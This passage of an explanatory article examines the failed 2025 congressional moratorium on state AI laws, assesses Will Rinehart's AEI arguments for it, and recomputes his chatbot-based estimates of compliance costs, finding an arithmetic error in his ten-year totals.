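# Will Rinehart and the American Enterprise Institute on federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

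## What was the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and why did the Senate reject it?

Will Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington. In *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an essay for AEI, he backed a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, though he preferred five.

The proposal, which both sides called the moratorium, was a few paragraphs in the budget bill that President Donald Trump named the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill, including the moratorium, by a single vote in May 2025. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the rest of the bill became law.

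The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress can also forbid the states outright to act on a subject, which is called express preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025) classify the moratorium as express preemption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Congress often sets a federal standard when it preempts state law, as it does for drugs and medical devices. The moratorium set no such standard, though existing federal law would still have applied to AI and Congress could have passed more.

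Most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd rule bars provisions unrelated to the budget from reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The sponsors of a ban on state AI laws could therefore include it in the 2025 reconciliation bill only if they tied it to federal money, and most of the changes they made to it that June were meant to meet that requirement.

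### What the House text barred

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. In the text that the U.S. Congress published, subsection (c) barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. This definition covers conventional credit scores as well as chatbot advice.

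The proposed moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing "any law" on AI, including laws already on the books. The National Retail Federation welcomed a pause on "both future and existing" state laws in its endorsement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Rinehart was mistaken when he wrote that the moratorium only stopped states from creating new AI rules.

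Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, examined which existing state laws the moratorium would block. Haykel worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied against the moratorium, but the clearest cases follow from its text. A 2024 Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell employees when they use it for employment decisions. A Utah law from the same year requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers in some circumstances. Haykel judged that both would probably become unenforceable. Texas's general data privacy law was a harder case because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. California and New Hampshire laws on how state agencies use AI would probably have remained enforceable, since they do not regulate AI in interstate commerce.

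The House bill listed these exceptions:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to help its adoption;
- laws that place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, for instance), unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions;
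- fees and bonds that are reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems;
- any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

Frazier and Thierer treated these as separate exemptions, so that ordinary laws against fraud or discrimination would still have applied to AI companies. But the bill joined the first three conditions with "and". Read literally, it spared only laws that met all three, which a fraud statute could not do because legislatures don't pass fraud statutes to promote AI. A court might still have reached the supporters' result by holding that a fraud statute does not regulate AI. Courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so, though Frazier and Thierer noted that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

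### Where the idea came from

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had suggested the idea in a 2024 position paper, calling it a "learning period". Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* quotes a passage in which he wanted to block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and to preempt "confusing" state and local rules. The 2025 bill took up only the part about the states. Thierer told an interviewer that he had written none of the bill's language but thought it "an ambitious approach", according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

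His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Washington Times (2024), arguing for AI preemption, recounted that the law began as a three-year moratorium. Congress made it permanent in 2016. The law shows that Congress can suspend state power over a young technology without creating a federal scheme to replace it. It is a weaker precedent for a moratorium as broad as the AI proposal, because it stopped taxes on internet access and "multiple and discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce but left the states free to regulate online business in other ways. The AI moratorium would have covered nearly every kind of state rule aimed at the technology, and its first term was more than three times as long.

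### From the House to the Senate

The moratorium first appeared in May 2025, in text from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats on the committee moved to delete it and lost 29 to 24, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*. On 22 May the full House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium 215 to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

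The moratorium's weakness in the Senate was procedural. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, argued that nobody could seriously call a decade without state AI regulation necessary for upgrading the Commerce Department's computers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, evidently saw this risk. On 5 June his committee released a version that moved the ban into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. A committee aide attributed the change to the Byrd rule, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

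The new version added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend program money on AI infrastructure. In the text reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), the ban kept almost the same wording but lost the exception for criminal penalties. The committee also required states to certify that they were complying with the moratorium, barred the Commerce Department from committing money to states that were not complying, and let the department take back grants it had already awarded to those states.

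The main dispute in June was over how much money this put at risk. Cruz maintained that the program was voluntary, and that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it wanted a share of the new $500 million. An even split among the 56 states and territories in BEAD would give each about $9 million, a small inducement for a large state.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, read the same words as a condition on the entire $42.45 billion. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she pointed out that the funding bar applied to money under "this section", which was the whole BEAD statute. The Commerce Department had already committed the original money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. She gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation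 and an AI disclosure law in force. On her reading, Utah's $317 million would have stayed frozen until the state certified compliance, even if it never asked for any of the new money.

Cantwell opposed the measure, but lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) read the text in much the same way. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought it most likely, though not certain, that a court would apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also warned that a company could probably invoke the text in court against a state's AI law, whatever the Commerce Department did about the grants, because it flatly provided that no state "may enforce" such laws. Airlines had used similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act against state laws in court.

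Even on Cruz's reading, more than $500 million was at stake, and a state would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars to gain a few million. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), his office accepted that a state could also lose its earlier broadband grant if it took some of the new money and then broke the moratorium.

By the time the parliamentarian cleared the provision on 21 June, its drafters had relabeled it a "temporary pause". Within days she reopened the question, and senators told reporters that she wanted a rewrite. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) linked the doubt to confusion over how much grant money the text would affect. Cruz meanwhile published revised language. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described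 the $500 million program as "optional" and promised that it would not affect technology-neutral state laws, such as those on consumer protection. On 27 June the parliamentarian again cleared the moratorium to stay in the reconciliation bill, but Cantwell and Cruz were still arguing three days later about what the broadband language meant.

### Supporters and opponents

Most public support came from business groups: the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Consumer Technology Association and the retailers. Conservative organizations such as Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth also supported the measure. Microsoft and Meta made it a top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters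 mainly argued that companies operating nationwide must obey a patchwork of differing state laws. State legislators had introduced most of the more than 1,000 AI bills proposed in the first five months of 2025. The Chamber argued that small firms would suffer most because they cannot afford to track them all. Others added that a fragmented market would slow the United States in its race with China, and that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, agreed, though he had signed the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending.

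The opposition was broader and more politically mixed. It included 17 Republican governors, and 40 state attorneys general urged Congress to let states protect their citizens from AI risks. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), the critics' common complaint was that safeguards should not be sacrificed for national consistency when state and local officials are often the first to hear of harm. Unions, civil rights groups, faith organizations and parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied against the provision. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, which rarely agree, both lobbied against it as well.

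Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the opposition among Republican senators. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that Republican dissenters argued the measure would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Senator John Cornyn of Texas told The Texas Tribune (2025) that he worried about what would happen to the AI law his state had just enacted. He was also reluctant to see Congress regulate AI and doubted it could do so fast enough.

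Blackburn was worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws protecting children online and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The country music industry had championed the act. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and let states enforce laws on child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, provided that these laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

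That proviso weakened the exemption, because a company could have challenged almost any such law as disproportionate. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June, citing problems with the language and saying the provision could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz said that Trump had called the agreement "terrific". He also said that it would have passed easily had Blackburn stayed, but this can't be checked because the Senate never voted on the compromise.

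### The vote of 1 July

Without Blackburn's support, Cruz was likely to lose. If all 47 Democrats voted together, they needed only four Republicans for a majority of 51, and four had publicly opposed him for weeks. In the early hours of 1 July, during the series of amendment votes that ends a reconciliation debate, the Senate considered an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell whose one operative line was "Strike section 40012." Cruz suggested a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the provision.

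The 99 senators who voted to strike the proposal included Cruz, its own sponsor (The Washington Times, 2025). He plainly still believed in it, since he had been trying to save it until the night before. But once the deal had collapsed, voting to keep the section could not rescue it and would have put senators on record against their own state's governor or attorney general. The count therefore overstates the opposition, and the roll call cannot show how many senators would have backed the five-year version.

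The amendment's sponsors did not reject federal rules either. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) printed Blackburn's full statement, in which she asked Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework before blocking state AI laws. Cantwell said the vote would allow work on "a new federal framework" for AI, but did not say whether that framework should displace state law.

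The Senate rejected a moratorium that would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with a federal standard, and that used broadband funding to pressure states to comply. LawAI concluded that the next moratorium would need to include some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing. Republicans in Congress were trying again before the end of the year.

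## Why did Rinehart give the moratorium only "two cheers", and do his arguments hold?

Rinehart writes about the economics of technology regulation and has estimated how much it costs businesses to comply with AI laws. AEI published his "Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!" on 17 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate vote. He gave the moratorium only two cheers because he thought ten years was too long. He otherwise supported it, arguing that states were writing bad AI laws, that those laws were becoming a patchwork, and that a pause would reassure investors and push Congress to act.

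### Badly drafted laws

His main example of bad drafting was the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Polis signed in May 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, insurance, housing, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required companies that developed these systems and those that used them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

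Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had trained the system on, how they had tested it for discrimination, and what its known limitations were. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and notify people before using a system to make a decision about them. Anyone who received an unfavorable decision was entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where feasible. A company that did all this was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

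Rinehart quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who mocked the act for specifying that calculators and spellcheckers do not count as AI unless they become "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision". Chilson slightly misdescribed the clause, which was about whether these tools were high-risk, not whether they were AI. But the drafting was even worse than he suggested, because the exemption had no effect. A system was high-risk only if it made an important decision or was a substantial factor in one, and these tools lost their exemption under the same conditions. An ordinary calculator probably wouldn't have counted as high-risk anyway, because a "substantial factor" under the act had to be generated by an AI system.

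Rinehart found it remarkable that Polis had signed the act and then backed a federal pause. But Polis had signed with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden cites the governor's letter from the day of signing and describes him as preferring a federal framework. The statement Rinehart quoted also called for "a strong national policy governing AI consumer protection" to supersede state law, and the moratorium contained no such policy.

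The act never took effect. Its duties were due to begin in February 2026, but in 2025 legislators failed to agree on how to narrow it and postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome by race or sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

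On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement. It drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires businesses to tell people when automated software will materially influence an important decision about them. Businesses must also explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law exempts calculators and spell-checking. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

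The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in *A view from DC* on 20 November. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that the lawsuit could delay it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the suit was continuing and enforcement was suspended. The attorney general was still drafting rules for the new law in October, and said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted.

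Rinehart was right about the Colorado AI Act, since even its sponsor came to think it went too far. He was also right that the European Union was reconsidering its own AI Act. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay it, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But Colorado rewrote its law before anyone had to obey it, which weakens the case for a federal ban. Rinehart could reply that Colorado did so under federal pressure, which Ropes & Gray considers part of the reason for the change.

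### Many bills, fewer laws

Colorado's law was also unusual. About a dozen bills in other states would have put broad obligations on businesses that use AI, but no state enacted a discrimination law like Colorado's in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that legislators were turning to narrower laws that require disclosure in particular uses.

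Rinehart cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that states had considered that year as evidence of a patchwork. The number is correct, but most bills fail, and most of those that pass do not regulate AI companies. MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in all of 2025 (*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). Only 28 of those laws, or about 2% of the bills introduced, put specific obligations on private companies that develop or use AI, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

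Hayden used MultiState's earlier count, from November 2025. By then, states had enacted 136 of 1,136 bills, and 26 of the new laws bound private companies. Of the other 110 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 regulated only the government's own use of AI, and 26 took other steps, such as setting up study groups. MultiState classed ten of the binding laws as mandates on developers, under 1% of the bills introduced. One was California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The other 16 applied to businesses that use AI, and nearly every one covered a single field. A Nevada law, for example, stops utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency.

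Hayden found that 33 of the 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, or 12%, regulated developers or deployers, and that those 33 came from only 12 states. He argued that states were moving toward a consensus on transparency, safety and accountability. He was open to some preemption, but thought Congress should tailor it narrowly and learn from what the states had done.

However, counting laws cannot show whether there is a patchwork. A company has to deal with one as soon as two states impose different duties on the same product, and laws with similar aims can still do that. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law, and Zweifel-Keegan compared them:

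| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Which software | Software that substantially replaces human decision-making | Software that materially influences a decision |
| Notice beforehand | Detailed, including any right to opt out | Brief; a prominent public notice is enough |
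| Afterwards | Access to information about the decision, and an appeal to a human if the business offers no opt-out | An explanation, correction of wrong data and human review |

Suppose a recruiter weighs a computer-generated score alongside other evidence and has the authority to overrule it. California's rules would probably not apply, but Colorado's would if the score affected the outcome. The employer can obey both states, since neither forbids what the other requires, but it has to work out what each requires.

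The patchwork has also grown since Rinehart wrote. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 passed such laws or similar ones in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Their provisions vary, and Georgia's law covers chatbots built into other platforms, which earlier proposals did not cover, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Eight of the 14 states were under full Republican control, so the trend is not confined to the Democratic states that preemption's supporters usually criticize.

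Rinehart thought that AI law was developing the way privacy law had. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and by his count 19 states had privacy laws by 2025, each with its own requirements. A senior technology executive told him that the company could defend its conduct legally but might never be "technically compliant". One unnamed person's remark cannot show how common the problem is or what it costs. The comparison with privacy law is a good one in California, where the new rules on automated decisions are regulations under the 2018 privacy act. It is weaker for most other state AI laws, because a general privacy law affects a wide range of businesses that handle personal data, while a law on AI in nursing or food delivery affects few.

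### Certainty for investors

Rinehart thought the strongest objection to the moratorium was that it "takes options off the table". If AI began to cause some new harm in the third year, states could not pass a law aimed at it. He answered that legislators' option to regulate discourages investment, because companies must allow for rules that may never come. A moratorium would trade some of the legislators' flexibility for more certainty in the market.

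In an invented example, a firm can invest 10 in a new product that will earn 14 if the state passes no new rule and 8 if it does. If the chance of a rule is p, the firm can expect to earn 14(1 − p) + 8p, or 14 − 6p. This is more than 10 only if p is below two-thirds. At a chance of three-quarters, the firm expects to earn 9.5, so it does not invest. If Congress barred the state from passing the rule, the firm would expect to earn 14 and would invest.

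Even a much smaller risk can delay investment. If the chance of a rule is one in four, investing at once brings an expected profit of 2.5. If the firm can instead wait for the legislature to decide, and invest only if there is no rule, it makes a profit of 4 three times out of four and nothing otherwise, which averages 3. Waiting is better unless the delay itself costs the firm more than 0.5 on average.

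Rinehart was therefore right that the possibility of regulation can hold back investment, but he gave no evidence of how much investment it was holding back. The rule's effects on people outside the firm also matter. In the illustration, the rule costs the firm 6, so if it would have spared other people 10 in harm, blocking it makes society worse off by 4.

Colorado's law is a good example of the uncertainty that worried him. Its start date moved from February to June 2026 and then to January 2027, when a different set of duties will apply. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses would not see final rules until shortly before the deadline, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Consumer groups including EPIC were asking for stronger rules,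 so businesses could not assume that the final version would be milder.

A moratorium would also have left considerable uncertainty. It would not have repealed state AI laws or stopped legislatures from passing more, so a company could have faced a decade's worth of new laws when the moratorium expired. Congress could have passed its own rules or ended the pause early at any time. On Cruz's reading of the Senate version, states that turned down the new broadband money could have kept enforcing their laws, and companies would have had to track which states had done so. A lasting federal standard would have reduced uncertainty more than a temporary pause.

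### Pressure on Congress

Rinehart wanted a federal standard too, and thought the moratorium would bring it sooner. He argued that members of Congress can avoid difficult decisions by pointing to state laws as a sign that the system is working. If states could not act, voters and businesses would have to take their demands to Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce.

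The opposite seems at least as likely. Companies want a federal AI law partly because it would free them from state laws. If they already had that freedom, they would have less reason to accept federal rules in return for it, and opponents of regulation would only need to block a bill until the pause was extended. The Internet Tax Freedom Act's temporary ban did become permanent, but the parallel is loose, because a ban on taxes doesn't need a federal replacement the way a ban on safety rules might. More recent events also suggest that state laws create pressure for federal ones. Hayden recounts that in March 2026, while states were still free to enforce their AI laws, the White House published a framework for a national standard and defended it by citing the danger of a patchwork of state laws.

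Rinehart's account of privacy law gives his argument more support. He blamed the lack of a federal privacy law largely on Senator Cantwell, who he said opposed any framework that would override California's act. (He called her the chair of the Commerce Committee, but Cruz held that post by then.) If existing state laws win defenders in Congress, pausing them early might make a national law easier to pass. But the example also shows how slowly Congress can move. Seven years after California acted, businesses faced 19 state laws and Congress had still not agreed on a national one.

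Rinehart preferred a five-year term. He accepted that AI was advancing rapidly and that a decade was a long time to leave it without state rules. Five years "might be the sweet spot", he wrote, because Congress would still have time to study the technology and legislate. But if Congress had moved as slowly on AI as it has on privacy, a five-year pause would have ended with no federal law. The five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn also failed, but Blackburn objected to its wording, so its failure is little evidence for or against Rinehart's preference.

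### Which existing laws would have survived

Rinehart wrongly claimed that the moratorium stopped only new AI rules. This conflicted with his own argument, because a ban on only new laws would not have affected his main example, the Colorado AI Act. He also assured readers that privacy, consumer protection and fraud laws would still apply to AI companies.

People disagreed about how far older, more general laws would have survived the moratorium. A generally applicable law applies whether or not AI is involved, and ordinary fraud statutes are the easiest case. Utah has a law clarifying that someone who commits fraud with AI is still guilty of fraud. Even if the moratorium had blocked that law, prosecutors could have relied on the ordinary fraud statute, provided courts accepted the supporters' reading of the bill.

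Privacy laws are harder because a single statute can contain both general rules and rules about automation. Connecticut and Minnesota, like Texas, let people opt out of having their personal data used for automated profiling in important decisions. Because this right covers only automated profiling, it might well have failed the House bill's test that AI and comparable non-AI systems be treated equally, even if the rest of the privacy law survived. California's new rules on automated decisions would have raised the same problem.

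Hayden judged that earlier attempts at preemption would also "very likely" have voided some state social media laws already in force. The House bill's broad definition of an automated decision system helps explain why. Social media companies use recommendation software to choose what each user sees, so a company could have argued that a law restricting those feeds for children regulated automated decision systems.

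Supporters of the moratorium had a better argument about discrimination. It is illegal to reject a job applicant because of race, whether a manager or a computer does it, and Hayden agreed that laws on algorithmic discrimination at best restate this. But Colorado's act also required employers to tell applicants when AI was being used, and to give rejected applicants the main reasons. Under the moratorium, rejected applicants could still have sued for discrimination, but Colorado's act would no longer have required employers to tell them that AI had played a part.

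## How did Rinehart estimate the cost of state AI laws, and how far can the figures be trusted?

In March 2025, three months before he endorsed the moratorium, Rinehart published a study of what it would cost businesses to comply with AI rules. He added estimates for a New York bill in June and a California bill in September. In all three, he used chatbots to estimate the work involved. The March totals contain an arithmetic error that makes them almost ten times too high, and the September totals probably contain it too.

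### The method and California's official estimate

Rinehart starts with the hours a firm would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. He multiplies the hours by an hourly wage to get the cost per firm, then multiplies that by the number of firms to get the cost to the economy. Finally, he adds up ten years of costs, discounting future ones at 2% a year, so a $102 bill due next year counts as $100 today.

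In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart applied this method to two sets of draft rules under California's privacy act. One required businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, such as selling it. The other required them to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, and to let them opt out. California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2024), had already commissioned an official cost estimate from economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University.

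After talking to people in industry, the economists assumed that a firm would spend 120 hours on risk assessments in the first year. They averaged the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. The privacy act covered 52,326 businesses, but the economists did not know how many would have to assess risks, so they calculated the total cost for a quarter, half and all of them. The results were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and they used the average, $207 million. They expected each later year to cost 15–30% of that, or $31–62 million.

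They had less information about the automated-decision rule, so they used their own judgment. They assumed each firm would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. The estimated total was $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million in each later year.

Rinehart objected to averaging the three scenarios and preferred to assume that every covered business would have to comply. But by his own account, the risk-assessment rule applied only to businesses that sell or share personal information, handle sensitive information, or automate significant decisions, so the all-firms scenario gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate. He had a better point about wages, because small firms without lawyers or programmers on staff would have to hire outsiders. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, the first year of risk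 assessments would cost a firm $17,760.

### What the chatbots estimated

Rinehart suspected that the official hours were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours. He included a third rule, which the federal Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed under President Joe Biden. The rule would have required companies with the most advanced AI models or the largest computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

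| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". ChatGPT's first-year figures do not fit that summary. Its range for risk assessments includes the official 120 hours, and its range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one. For federal reporting, ChatGPT's figure is 16% lower than the official figure, and Grok's is only 14% higher.

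His claim is better supported for later years. All three chatbots put the continuing work on risk assessments above the official range, and Claude and Grok put it about seven or eight times higher. But for automated decisions, ChatGPT's 40–150 hours a year overlapped with the official 36–108. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), published that June, Rinehart described the results more accurately, writing that the chatbots' figures were often similar to the official baseline but with higher continuing costs.

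### The error in the ten-year totals

Rinehart used the official inputs to estimate that, over ten years, risk assessments would cost $4–7 billion and the automated-decision rule $18–28 billion. These totals cannot be right, because $207 million in the first year and $62 million in each of the next nine add up to only $765 million, and discounting would reduce that sum.

If the first year counts in full and each later year is discounted at 2%, then $1 a year for the nine later years is worth $8.16 today. The correct range for risk assessments is therefore:

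- low: $207 million + ($31 million × 8.16) = $460 million
- high: $207 million + ($62 million × 8.16) = $713 million

Rinehart seems to have mistakenly multiplied the total cost over ten years by 9.16, a factor that should be applied to one year's cost when the cost is the same every year. Ten yearly payments of $1, starting now, are worth $9.16 today, so the factor already accounts for all ten years. In the high case, $765 million × 9.16 is $7.0 billion, the figure he published. The same calculation reproduces his other totals for the California rules. The article has no correction.

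| Ten-year cost | As published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official average | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.46–0.71 billion |
| Risk assessments, all firms | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.79–1.2 billion |
| Risk assessments, all firms, Claude's and Grok's hours | $47.3–74.1 billion | $4.8–7.5 billion |
| Automated decisions, official average | $18–28 billion | $1.9–2.9 billion |
| Automated decisions, all firms | $31–49 billion | $3.2–4.9 billion |

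(The last row assumes 300 hours per firm, the midpoint of the official range. Rinehart argued for using the full 360, but his published totals match 300.)

The error inflates every total by nearly the same factor, so it barely changes the ratios between them. But Rinehart's main comparison used totals that covered different numbers of businesses. He wrote that the estimates from Claude and Grok for the cost of risk assessments were ten times as high as California's. The Claude and Grok total covered compliance by all 52,326 businesses, while the official average was equivalent to compliance by 58% of them. When both totals include every business, the ratio is about six. He also wrote that Grok's highest figure for automated decisions was more than six times the official one, but that ratio falls below four when both figures include every business.

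The correction matters for judging whether the rules are worth their cost. With the official inputs, the two sets of rules together would cost about $2.3–3.6 billion over ten years, or $60 to $90 for each of California's 39 million residents. Rinehart's totals work out to $570 to $900 per resident.

Both versions also estimate the cost of the draft rule on automated decisions rather than the final rule, which may well cost less. The draft covered extensive profiling and the use of personal data for training, while the final rule applies to software that substantially replaces human decision-making.

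### New York's RAISE Act

Rinehart's June article, which first appeared in *City Journal*, was about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill covered AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. As Rinehart described it, developers of these models would have had to follow set testing procedures, pay for regular outside audits, report dangerous incidents and keep detailed test records for five years. He asked the leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take one company. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He published no ten-year total, so the discounting error does not affect these figures.

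He equated the first-year work to that of a full-time employee and warned supporters of the bill not to dismiss such costs. But the cost is small for these companies. Even at $250 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $700,000, or 0.7% of the minimum cost of training one covered model. The bill's ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models would have been a stronger objection, because delaying a major product could cost a developer far more than paperwork, and the chatbots' estimates of hours exclude that cost.

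The hours may not be reliable either. Someone posted online a Claude estimate for the same bill, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, whose highest figures of 2,800 and 1,600 hours nearly match the top of Rinehart's ranges. Nothing confirms that he used it, but it is a good example of what can go wrong. Claude split the work into eight tasks, and the hours for those tasks do not add up to its totals:

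| | Sum of the eight tasks | Total Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,900–2,600 hours | 2,100–2,800 hours |
| Each later year | 800–1,115 hours | 1,200–1,600 hours |

Anyone who copied the totals without checking them would have overstated the continuing work by more than 40%.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the final version's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. These developers must publish a framework describing how they approach specific aspects of developing advanced models, follow it, and review it every year. Rinehart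 estimated the hours for an earlier, more demanding version of the bill. A company that already has a framework for California should also be able to reuse much of it in New York.

### California's AB 1018

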